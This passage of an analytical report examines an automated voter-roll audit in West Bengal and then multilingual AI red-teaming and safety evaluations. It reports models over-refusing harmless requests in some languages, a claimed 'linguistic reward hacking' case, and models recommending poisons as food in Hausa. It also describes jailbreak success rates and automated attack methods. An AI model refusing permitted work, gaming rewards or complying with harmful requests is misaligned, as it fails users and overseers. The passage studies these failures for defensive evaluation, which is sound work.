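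A single case can have several causes. A woman might receive a notice because of how her father's name was spelled, then lose her vote because she had no document linking her to him. Someone who moved to West Bengal after 2002 might have no relative on the old roll. A digitisation error can look the same, because a voter whose family is on the paper roll will seem to have no link to it if the computer misread the entry.

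A comparison with Madhya Pradesh also suggests that Bengali spelling alone did not cause the flags in West Bengal. The same software initially flagged 23.5 million voters in Madhya Pradesh, or 41% of the electorate, although the main language there is Hindi, which has more digital resources than Bengali. Bad scans, strict rules or typing errors could produce large numbers of flags in any language.

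The strongest evidence of unequal treatment concerns religion. The Wire classified the surnames on the lists of people removed by judicial officers and estimated that 70% were Muslim, compared with 24% of the electorate. Surnames don't always indicate religion (both Hindus and Muslims use Biswas, for instance), but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Flags for logical discrepancies were also concentrated in Muslim-majority districts near the Bangladesh border, where the software had at first found few voters without a link to 2002.

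Critics attribute the gap to political or religious targeting. Variable spellings of Arabic and Persian names, larger families and missing documents could also produce it, and several of these causes may have combined. To separate them, an auditor would need to know which rule triggered each flag and why the officer removed the voter. If Muslim and Hindu voters with the same kind of flag and equally good documents had different removal rates, the officers' decisions would be suspect. If those rates were similar but the software flagged Muslims far more often, the auditor should examine the rules and the transliteration.

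### Why 91% is not the error rate

In the August figures, 91% of decided appeals ended with the voter on the roll. This doesn't show what share of the pending appeals are valid or what share of the removals were wrong.

The 91% figure mixes two kinds of case, so it is not strictly an overturn rate. The Wire points out that the official table would count a voter as included whether she won her own appeal or a tribunal rejected someone else's challenge to her.

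The decided appeals also weren't a random sample. Tribunals may have started with urgent cases or those with the clearest documents, and the reported success rate has changed as they worked. In July, a senior lawyer put it at 70%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Seeks EC, Bengal Govt Response on Plea Over Voter Deletions*. In November, Bhushan put it at about 93%. These are advocates' figures and may cover different sets of cases, but the change is a good reason not to apply any of them to undecided appeals.

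Even if all 75,443 people had been deleted voters, they would make up only 2.8% of those removed by judicial officers. The true share of wrongful removals could be far higher, and the success rate so far is worrying. To help estimate that share, the tribunals could decide a random sample of 1,000 appeals by deleted voters, which would show the percentage that succeed to within about 3 percentage points. This would take about two days at their early pace of 552 decisions a day. They would also need a second sample, drawn from deleted voters who never appealed.

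### Where correction failed

Recognising the error was often the easiest of the five steps from a wrong answer to a correction. Manali Dey, an actor, knew that the Nitai De in her papers and the Netai De on the 2002 roll were the same man, her father. Understanding what to do about the error was harder. A public-interest petition asked the Supreme Court to order step-by-step appeal instructions in Bengali, Hindi and English, which suggests that many voters had no instructions they could follow.

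Voters could object, but the process was very burdensome. They had to queue at a hearing or send a representative, and if they lost, they had 15 days to appeal. Those who missed the deadline had no clear way to be reinstated. The state government decided to keep paying welfare benefits to deleted voters who had appealed, and an official said those who had not would get none.

The worst failure before the election came at the fourth step, where somebody has to understand the objection. Booth-level officers were well placed to do this. One said that half of the voters summoned in his area could have stayed at home if the Commission had let him review their cases. Another said "I will not risk it" and sent a notice to everyone on the list, even when a name differed by only a syllable. The judicial officers had more authority but very little time. Some came from Odisha and Jharkhand, where the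 main languages are Odia and Hindi, so an auditor should also check whether they could read Bengali documents.

At the last step, the tribunals had the power to restore voters but did so too slowly. At 552 decisions a day, they would need more than ten years to clear the deleted voters' appeals, even if they heard no other cases. The November order should shorten the wait, but it came too late to restore anyone's vote in the spring election.

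Restoring one voter also leaves the software unchanged, so the next revision could flag her again. The Commission could prevent some of these repeat flags by adding every pair of spellings that a tribunal accepts to a list of equivalent names. Before the next revision, it should run the software on a few thousand voters from each community and have Bengali readers check the flags. It should also let booth-level officers dismiss a flag that is based only on spelling, as long as they record the reason and somebody audits a sample.

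## Red-teaming by native speakers

Red-teaming could have exposed many of the Election Commission's spelling problems before officials summoned anyone. Unlike an appeal, it can prevent harm. Developers do most red-teaming in English. They can cover another language cheaply by translating an English test, but a translated test includes only the dangers its English-speaking writers thought of.

### What a translated test misses

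OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, was the subject of a public red-teaming competition in 2025. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) tested it in Hausa. The model recommended two poisons as healthy food. One was *fiya-fiya*, a common insecticide, and the other was *shinkafar bera*, a rat poison whose name literally means "rat's rice". Inuwa-Dutse then surveyed 61 people about the two products. All but one knew they were toxic, and that person had never heard of them.

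An English test might well ask about poisons by their chemical names, which a translator could leave unchanged. The translated test would then leave out the names people use at the market in Kano.

The published answers suggest that the model hadn't learned these names. It mistook the insecticide for moringa leaves and the rat poison for a locust. Inuwa-Dutse blames "linguistic reward hacking", meaning that the model puts fluent Hausa ahead of truth and safety. But he could see only the model's output, and a gap in its vocabulary would explain these two answers equally well. The fix depends on the cause, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests won't help if it mistakes a poison for a vegetable. It would have to learn the product names or learn to flag words it doesn't recognize.

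Inuwa-Dutse didn't report asking the same questions in English, so we can't tell from the study how much of the problem is due to Hausa. He also worded his questions as if the products had health benefits. The survey was an inexpensive and convincing check that the advice was dangerous. It also suggests that most respondents would have rejected the advice, which is most dangerous to people who don't know the product.

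Stereotypes also vary from place to place. In 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked experts from nine Asian countries which biases mattered most in their own countries, starting from the categories in an American test. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the Indian experts added caste. The Vietnamese experts said that people in their country tend to favour the old over the young, the reverse of the usual Western concern.

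Some of these biases are invisible to outsiders even in English. One model wrote a story about three Singaporean prisoners in which the gambler had a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The story contains no slur, and a reader who didn't know Singapore's stereotypes would probably see nothing wrong. In Thai, a model accepted a false, insulting definition of an idiom that people use for someone clever or experienced.

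Image generators have similar problems. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected about 26,000 examples of their failures from people in the Global South, deliberately recruiting outside the major cities. It found harms that existing safety frameworks did not cover.

### The Singapore challenge

IMDA ran its red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit that organises public tests of AI systems. It had two rounds:

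| | In person, November 2024 | Online, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Countries | 9 | 7 |
| Answers that testers flagged as biased | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Flagged answers that annotators accepted | 1,335 (60%) | 1,887 (61%) |

The nine countries were China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Besides English, participants used Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, and the online round added Tamil. Most of these languages have far more digital text than Hausa, so the challenge provides little evidence about the worst-served languages.

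The four models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages from the national programme AI Singapore. Testers didn't know which model they were using. All four are now about two years old or more, so the results don't describe current models.

Testers had to behave like ordinary users, not attackers, and they still found bias easily. In the in-person round, 86% of the accepted answers took only one prompt. The scoring encouraged this by giving three points for a success with one prompt and one point for a success with three prompts.

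The main finding was that annotators accepted 67.2% of the flagged answers in regional languages, compared with 49.2% in English. These are shares of only the answers that testers had already flagged. The Straits Times article *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* (Chia, 2025) incorrectly presented them as shares of all the models' answers. IMDA's report doesn't give the total number of answers, so the overall rate of bias in each language is unknown.

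Even the comparison between languages is doubtful. In the in-person round, IMDA staff judged the English answers, while one annotator per country judged the others. The gap of 18 points could therefore partly reflect stricter judging in English. The prompts also differed. IMDA calls the results indicative. IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025) notes that participants from some countries found it easier to get harmful answers in English. The challenge was better at finding local kinds of bias than at measuring how common they were.

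### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

In the RedVox speech tests, some replies were harmless because the model had misunderstood the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026) found the same effect in written Yoruba. The researchers gave six models 400 harmful requests in each of English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, covering abuse, dangerous instructions, political manipulation and stereotypes. They adapted 172 of the requests from English test sets and wrote the other 228 for Nigeria. Two native speakers per language judged a sample of 2,160 answers, recording separately whether each was harmful and whether the model had understood the request.

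| Model | Refused: English → Yoruba | Harmful: English → Yoruba | Harmful: Pidgin | Understood: Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% → 55% | 13% → 6% | 12% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47% → 1% | 18% → 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% → 0% | 16% → 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% → 0% | 34% → 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% → 1% | 13% → 1% | 28% | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 5% → 0% | 60% → 25% | 48% | 28% |

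Qwen3 gave the fewest harmful answers in Yoruba, but it understood just 8% of the requests, so counting only harmful answers would make it look like the safest model. Llama 3.1 sometimes repeated the question, and Aya sometimes repeated a greeting. Gemini is the only model in the table that understood Yoruba well and gave few harmful answers. Newer models know much more Yoruba, so poor comprehension no longer prevents them from giving harmful answers.

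Refusals can mislead in the same way. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found that a small Qwen model refused many harmful requests in Hausa before any safety training in the language. Almost all the refusals were of poor quality, and the researchers attributed them to the model's weak Hausa. For each language, a tester should therefore report how often the model understood the request and responded safely, understood it and responded harmfully, or did not understand it.

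The comprehension scores may be unreliable. GPT-4o Mini scored 50% in English and 72% in Yoruba, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English requests, so the annotators may have counted many of its refusals as failures to understand. They can't have done the same for Gemini, which refused 69% of the English requests and scored 98% for comprehension.

In Pidgin, stereotypes were the hardest problem. The models gave harmful answers to 44% of these requests, compared with 26% in English.

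Yoruba has around 42 million speakers, yet Anyanwu and colleagues struggled to find qualified people. They used Google Translate to draft the Yoruba requests, then had a native linguist correct them. With only two annotators per language, the researchers had to settle disagreements themselves. The study is therefore partly a test translated from English and judged by native speakers. It could find Nigerian dangers that the team had described in English, but it was less likely to find dangers that depend on Yoruba idiom.

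### Choices for the organiser

Testers are scarce partly because organisers look for them in only a few places. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), Japan's six participants in Singapore came from universities, national AI bodies and an industry association. Such people are easy to train, but they may not know the word farmers use for rat poison. *Amplify Initiative* (2025) looked for people with professional or academic expertise in a subject and, if possible, practical experience. It then taught them how language models can cause harm and how to write test questions. Training subject experts seems a better way to find dangerous advice about medicines, farming or money.

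The number of testers also affects which faults are found. IMDA's figure of about 30 accepted answers per person implies roughly 45 testers in the in-person round, or five per country. The 54 participants therefore probably included the annotators. If each tester has a 5% chance of finding a particular fault, five testers have a 23% chance of finding it between them, and fifty have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95ⁿ for n testers). This assumes that testers search independently, which is probably untrue of five colleagues from similar institutes.

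IMDA published its testers' guide in English, and its annotators had to know English as well as their regional language. Requiring English makes an exercise easier to run, but it excludes the people who most need a system to work in their own language. The tailor in Kano could take part if the organiser translated the guide, let testers explain their findings in Hausa or a mixture of languages, and translated the explanations afterwards.

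Paying for each accepted finding encourages people to submit many doubtful ones. In Singapore, where testers earned points for each success, annotators rejected about 40% of submissions. An hourly wage with a bonus for new kinds of fault would probably work better. *AfriGuard* (2026) provides a useful staffing model. Three native speakers per language work under a coordinator who recruits them and checks their work, and contracts state the purpose and the pay.

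Native speakers may have to read abuse aimed at their own community. Anyanwu and colleagues told annotators beforehand what they would see. Organisers should also limit testers' hours, let them skip topics and offer support from someone who speaks their language. In a small community, people may be able to identify a tester who asked about religion or politics, so organisers should get testers' permission before publishing their names.

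The person who found a fault shouldn't be its only judge. Two other speakers should assess it independently, and a third should settle any disagreement. For dangerous advice, at least one judge should know the subject. Judges also need a category for unclear cases, since IMDA's annotators had trouble choosing between "harmful" and "not harmful". One tester flagged a model for suggesting cities in Bihar to a Bihari man looking for a partner, but IMDA notes that many Indians look for partners within their own region. When agreement was low, *AfriGuard* asked annotators to recheck their work without telling them which answers were in dispute, and agreement improved.

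### How far software can replace testers

Automated red-teaming uses one model to write questions for another, and often a third to judge the answers. It can try thousands of variations overnight, repeat them for every new version of the model, and hold long conversations that would take people a lot of time. Anyanwu and colleagues cite an automated study in which models were about 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one in English, and up to 195% more when the conversation was also in another language. Their own study used single questions, so it could have missed such failures.

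Automation can also produce useful local material. *SEA-Guard* (2026) used AI agents to write safety examples for Southeast Asia because native annotators were scarce. Safety filters trained on these examples detected regionally sensitive content better than existing filters.

The main weakness of automated red-teaming is that the attacking model and the judge may have the same gaps as the model under test. An attacking model without the word for a poison in its vocabulary is unlikely to generate prompts about it, and a judge that mistakes rat poison for a locust may approve a recipe. Anyanwu and colleagues conclude that automated judges can't yet replace native speakers in Yoruba and Pidgin. The United Nations Development Programme's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* goes further, stating that most low-resource languages still can't be systematically tested for safety.

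An organiser can measure this weakness by comparing the faults found by software with those found by native speakers. Suppose speakers find 100 distinct faults in a Hausa chatbot, and an automated search finds 30 of them. The software has missed 70 faults, no matter how many questions it tried. It may also have found faults that the speakers missed, so the organiser should count those too. For now, it is probably best for people to look for new kinds of fault and for software to produce variations and rerun them, with speakers checking a sample of the results.

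### Whether anyone fixed the faults

None of the three main exercises seems to have produced a well-documented fix, one where the developer identifies the finding, changes the system and shows in a new test that the fault is gone.

After the Singapore challenge, a spokesman for AI Singapore told the Straits Times that its developers were studying the findings to improve SEA-LION. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* describes later work on the model's safety, but no published test appears to link that work to particular findings from 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' paper, reports that the challenge provided data for new tests and doesn't mention any changes to models.

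Singapore held another challenge in 2026, in which participants from 14 countries looked for leaks of private data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026) reports that protections were inadequate across languages. Because the challenge tested for leaks rather than bias, its results can't show whether the biases found in 2024 remain.

Inuwa-Dutse reports no reply from OpenAI about gpt-oss-20b. Even if OpenAI released a corrected version, people could keep using the copies they had already downloaded. Anyanwu and colleagues plan to release their test for others to use, but describe no response from developers. Their paper is recent, and most developers have little reason to repair models they have already replaced.

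Developers may have fixed some of these faults without announcing it, and others may have disappeared as models improved in each language. Asking a current model about the two Hausa poisons would take only minutes, but one correct answer wouldn't show that it can recognize the names of other dangerous products.

A proper repair takes more work. The Hausa safety study trained its Qwen model on material built from 10,000 prompts. People corrected the translations of 3,000 prompts, and software translated the other 7,000. No version of the model was best at all three of safety, helpfulness and fluency, so a developer has to check that a repaired model still answers harmless questions in good Hausa.

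Organisers have the most influence over a developer before testing starts, so they should get the developer to name someone to receive the findings, agree on a date for a reply and accept that the results will become public before they begin. After the next release, the speakers who found each fault should repeat their questions and add new versions that the developer hasn't seen, because the developer could pass the original questions by blocking their exact wording.

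## Running a safety evaluation in many languages

Native speakers can find a fault that nobody else had thought of, but a handful of examples can't show how often a model fails, or whether it fails more in Hausa than in English. A safety evaluation measures this by giving the model the same large set of prompts in every language and counting the acceptable answers. The tester chooses the languages, translates or writes the prompts, runs the model, labels the answers and compares the results with English. A careless choice at any step can create a false gap between languages or hide a real one.

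Government bodies from eight countries and the EU followed these steps in a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The report came out in January 2026, but the tests were run in the months before February 2025, so the scores don't reflect current models. The main aim was to improve the method, and the report openly discusses what went wrong.

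### Choosing languages and varieties

The organisers wanted a mix of well-resourced and poorly resourced languages, and they needed fluent staff at the participating institutes. Requiring fluent staff is sensible, but it favours languages that a government body already supports. Kiswahili was the only African language. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least two languages from each of the six resource classes, with a variety of regions and scripts, for a total of about 20 to 25. That would suit a developer who sells a model worldwide, but a tax office in Kano needs far fewer languages and should choose them based on who uses its chatbot.

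The tester also has to choose a variety of each language, and the choice can greatly affect the results. The Canadian team translated its prompts into formal Farsi, although it expected that native speakers might chat with a model informally. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites an Indonesian test in which models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and Javanese.

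### Translating or writing the prompts

The full set for the joint exercise had 699 prompts from three existing collections. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which are designed to trick a model into breaking its instructions, and 148 concerned privacy. The other 300 covered violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, with 100 prompts each. Most were requests that a model should handle carefully, but some were harmless.

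Vij and colleagues count more than 6,000 new translations. Nine full sets would contain 6,291, but the Cantonese team used only 148 prompts and the Farsi team 248, so the count may include translations that the main tests left out. Neither team tested jailbreaks, which were the hardest category, so their overall scores are not comparable with those for Japanese or Korean.

Small changes in wording altered some of the tests. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent. Other prompts were translated accurately but didn't suit the language's speakers. Telugu speakers would rarely ask about a pupil at a Japanese high school, and one model garbled both the pupil's name and the school's. A prompt that depended on T. S. Eliot's copyright made little sense for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

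Established test sets have similar flaws. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), native speakers checked 945 translations from MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful requests, and found problems in 106 (11%). In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". An automated check also rated 45 of the 315 English originals as harmless or mostly harmless, including a request for ways to stop criminals from using a stolen credit card number. A simple count of refusals would treat refusing that request as a success, even though it fails the user.

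Mustafa and Wu describe a process in which a language model rewrites machine translations and people then correct them, which cut the error rate in Bengali from 71% to 12%. But *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and concludes that translated English tests don't adequately represent harms rooted in local culture.

Speakers can instead write prompts from scratch. For one Arabic test set, 110 native speakers in eight countries wrote 12,000 prompts, although about two-thirds of the writers came from Egypt. Prompts that differ between languages can't be compared directly with English ones, so a tester also needs a translated set to measure the gap. The locally written prompts can cover dangers such as rat poison referred to by its Hausa name.

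Both sets should include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), for instance, uses 199 harmful prompts in each of six languages along with 200 others that measure unnecessary refusals.

### Running the model

The joint exercise used the results of one run per language. The testers had first repeated the English run three times and the Japanese run twice, and found the results consistent enough. Results may be less consistent in languages with less data. Zhang and colleagues ran every prompt ten times and found that models were more likely to vary between refusing and complying across runs in low-resource languages. If a model complies with a harmful request one time in five, it will look safe on that request in 80% of single runs.

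A tester also needs about 250 prompts in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptable answers from 85% to 75%. The Japanese team reported that one model gave acceptable answers to 91.7% of 48 privacy prompts in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer.

Testers should run the system as the public would use it. In the joint exercise, the testers pasted the operator's instructions and the user's request into a single message. Many products keep these separate so that the model can give priority to the operator, and combining them may have made the jailbreaks more effective. A developer who adapts a model to Hausa should repeat the safety test afterwards. Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a new language can weaken its safety even when the training data are harmless.

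The models often answered in the wrong language. One of the two replied in English to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts, and one of them did the same for 35% of the Farsi prompts and half of the Cantonese ones. Some of these answers were safe, but they would be useless to someone who can't read English. The Malay team suggested adding "please respond in Malay" to each prompt. This would make the safety results easier to interpret, but it would hide a fault that ordinary users run into. A better solution is to leave the prompts unchanged and separately report the share of answers in the user's language.

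### Labelling the answers

Human annotators decided whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. An automated judge answered the same two questions, and the human label took precedence when the two labels differed.

Farsi, Cantonese and Telugu each had one annotator. Korean had four, who sometimes disagreed sharply and changed their minds when they read an answer again, so labels from a single annotator are probably much less certain than they appear. According to the Japanese team, annotators could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided. This may have made them more likely to agree with the judge.

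Annotators treated warnings differently. Models often said that something was illegal and then explained how to do it, which the main report treats as a typical unacceptable answer. But the Cantonese annotator accepted instructions for making a fake video of a public figure because the answer included a warning and the guidelines seemed to allow it. Such differences between annotators probably explain only a small part of the gap between languages here, since Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches with English came from real differences in the answers.

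The table gives the share of labels on which the judge and the annotators differed, along with one other finding for each language:

| Language | Judge and annotators differed | Other finding |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Jailbreaks worked on one model 63.7% of the time, against 26.3% in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Some answers were nonsense that annotators marked as harmless |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Three kinds of jailbreak worked more than half the time |
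| Farsi | 8.9% | 21 of 496 answers were unacceptable in Farsi but acceptable in English |
| French | 8.3% | Average scores were within about 1 point of English |
| Korean | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Both models often replied in Mandarin |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 points in one category |
| Malay | 5% or less | Some answers drifted into Indonesian or English |
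| English | 5% or less | Privacy scores were lower than in several other languages |

The amount of text in a language doesn't predict how often these disagreements occur. Japanese has far more text than Kiswahili but had the highest rate, and French had a higher rate than Malay. The mix of prompts explains some of the differences, because jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every language where teams tested them, except English. Cantonese may have a low rate partly because its team left jailbreaks out.

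The percentages also seem to combine disagreements about safety with disagreements about what counts as a refusal. The French annotators agreed with the judge on acceptability in 97% of cases, so most of the 8.3% probably concerns refusals. The Japanese team published more detail for 800 of its answers. The judge and the annotators differed on 218, but for 159 of these, both found the answer acceptable and disagreed only about whether it was a refusal.

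The other 59 cases are more worrying because the judge accepted answers that a person had rejected. The annotators found 111 unacceptable answers, so the judge missed more than half. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted. A tester who relied on this judge alone would conclude that the models were much safer in Japanese than they were, so testers need to check a judge's ratings against those of speakers of each language.

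### How the ten languages compared with English

Averaged across the languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The report doesn't identify which model was which. Vij and colleagues conclude that safety outside English lags slightly behind, with every language within about 10% to 15% of the English result. "Slightly" may be too mild, because if 90% of answers are acceptable in English and 80% in another language, the rate of unacceptable answers is twice as high in that language.

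An overall score can also hide a large gap in one category. The jailbreak success rate against one model was 37 percentage points higher in Japanese than in English. Since jailbreaks made up 36% of the full set, this would lower the overall score by only about 13 points if every other category matched English. In French, both models did 6 to 8 points better than in English on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks, so the differences almost cancelled out in the average.

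Averages across languages can mislead in the same way. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed published harmlessness scores in ten languages. The open model Vicuna averaged 69 out of 100 but scored only 18 in Bengali. ChatGPT averaged 86 and Google's PaLM 2 averaged 82, but PaLM 2's lowest score was higher than ChatGPT's. Yong and colleagues recommend publishing the worst score beside the average, and a tester can easily do this for categories as well as languages.

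### How often the verdict changes between languages

A model can have similar average scores in two languages and still treat many individual requests differently. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) looked for such differences in 12 South Asian languages. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them. Ten models answered every prompt in every language. GPT-4o then labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

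All 12 versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. One differing label is enough to break exact agreement, so Pattnayak and Chowdhuri overstate the result when they describe it as a different verdict in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only 12% of the time. On a less strict measure, the models' consistency ranged from 58% for Mistral 7B to 85% for Grok-3.

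Some of the disagreements are also harmless. The labelling rules let an appropriate refusal count as either "safe" or "refusal", so two equally good answers could get different labels. The judge also made errors. In a check of 3,000 answers, its agreement with human annotators was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also cut off every answer at 200 tokens, which may have left some incomplete, and the rules classed incomplete answers as ambiguous.

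The differences between models are too large for these problems to explain:

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 | 78.7% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

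The two small models that scored lowest were unsafe and evasive. Mistral refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. The labels "ambiguous" and "refusal" were most common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, while results were better in Hindi and Marathi. All 60,000 answers were to prompts in South Asian languages, so they can't show how far results in each language fall behind those in English.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

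A model may give a harmful answer to a request in Swahili because the model is weak in general, because the request is unusually hard to refuse, because the model is less safe in Swahili, or because the translation is bad. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method from school examinations. Examiners can compare many pupils' answers to many questions to tell whether a pupil is weak or a question is hard, which they couldn't tell from one wrong answer.

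In simplified form, the method estimates four numbers for each answer:

P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R − D − L − X))

R is the model's general robustness, D is the difficulty of the prompt in English, and L is the difficulty the language adds across all prompts. X is any further difficulty specific to this prompt in this language. In an invented example, a model has a robustness of 2 and a prompt has a difficulty of 0.5, so the chance of a safe answer in English is 82%. If Swahili adds 0.3, the chance falls to 77%. If this prompt is especially hard in Swahili and adds another 0.9, the chance falls to 57%.

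The estimate of L rises when most models do worse on nearly every prompt in a language. If they do worse on just one prompt in that language, the estimate of X rises instead, and a speaker should check the translation. Zhang and colleagues used 40 prompts that behaved almost identically in every language as fixed points, because without them a harder language would look the same in the results as a batch of harder translations. The full version also allows a model to be stronger or weaker in particular languages, and gives more weight to prompts that clearly separate safe models from unsafe ones.

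They applied this to 1.9 million answers in ten languages from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. The study tested 16 models with various settings for how random their answers are, for a total of 61 configurations. Unexpectedly, 22 of the 61 failed more often in English than in low-resource languages. The non-reasoning Grok models gave harmful answers to 35.4% of requests in English but 18.8% in Bengali. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern, with their worst results in Swahili or Javanese.

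The 22 configurations come from only three model families (all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 from Claude), and most models appear several times with different settings. DeepSeek's failure rate was only about 3% overall, so its gap between languages can't have been large.

Many harmless answers in Yoruba came from models misunderstanding the request, but that explains little here, since it accounted for only 2.2% of Grok's answers. Another possible explanation is that harmful requests written in English lose some of their force in translation. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because a second test set gave a similar result, with 22 of 53 configurations failing most in English. But that set also relied on translation, and it was run on eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT ones. Whether a model is weaker in English seems to depend partly on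 which prompts the tester uses.

Prompt-specific problems were most common in the languages with the least data. In Javanese, 44% of prompts were harder than the language's general difficulty would predict, as were 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of this variation, though six severe mistranslations were among the most extreme cases. Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI. A tester can use these estimates to decide which prompts speakers should review first.

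### Are models both less safe and less useful?

Lucas and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They argue that speakers of low-resource languages face a "Dual Curse", because models give them more harmful answers and are also worse at helping with ordinary requests. Their main figures come from tests of GPT-4 published in 2024. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1% in English to about 35% in low-resource languages, including 32% in Hausa and 38% in Igbo. The share of instructions that the model followed fell by about 20 percentage points. Lucas and colleagues say that these results need independent replication.

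They also argue that safety training creates the gap. Before this training, Meta's Llama 2 gave harmful answers 77.4% of the time in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones. Afterwards, the rates fell to 35.6% and 57.0%. Lucas and colleagues blame reward models, which in the tests they cite did no better than chance at picking the better answer in low-resource languages. They conclude that developers must build safety into pre-training, the first stage of training.

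The evidence supports the first part of this argument better than the second. Llama 2's rate of harmful answers in low-resource languages still fell by 23 points, so later training helped, though less than in other languages. The paper's own experiment with English dialects supports the same conclusion. Twenty safety filters were right 82.8% of the time in standard American English and 67.1% on average in 50 other dialects. Training on examples from the dialects reduced the overall gap to 0.2 points or less, although the filters still missed more harmful content in six dialects. Lemofouet and colleagues also describe several recent methods that make models safer in low-resource languages without repeating pre-training.

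In the study of 61 configurations, the GPT results fit the Dual Curse prediction that models are less safe in low-resource languages, but the gap must be much smaller than in the 2024 tests. No GPT configuration had an average failure rate above 6.6% across the ten languages. A rate of 35% in both Swahili and Javanese would bring the average to 7% even with no failures in the other eight. The two sets of tests used different prompts, so comparing them doesn't strictly measure progress. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test Hausa or Igbo, or check how useful the models were.

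The best recent models may have closed the safety gap between English and other languages on standard tests. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores in July 2026, in English and on average across four languages (English included). These scores may also mean that the test has become too easy to reveal a gap in the best models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 on the four-language average, so its average in the other three languages was about 0.49.

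Less is known about usefulness, because few testers measure it alongside safety. Mustafa and Wu cite a test in which Claude was less likely to give harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more likely to object to harmless requests. Counting only harmful answers would make Arabic speakers look better served than English speakers. Lucas and colleagues sensibly propose reporting, for every language, both how often attacks succeed and how often the model refuses a request that local people consider legitimate.

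As in the red-teaming tests in Yoruba, poor language ability can distort both figures. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids this by giving the model fixed answers and comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. This separates the model's preference from its grammar, but a tester still has to check the model's written answers, because those are what users receive.

### What existing tests cover

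Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 test sets from 2019 to 2026, 27 on safety and 10 on general ability. Only 7 of the 27 safety sets focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 ability sets. Collecting suitable data is therefore possible, but safety researchers have done less of it. Lemofouet and colleagues add that African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions.

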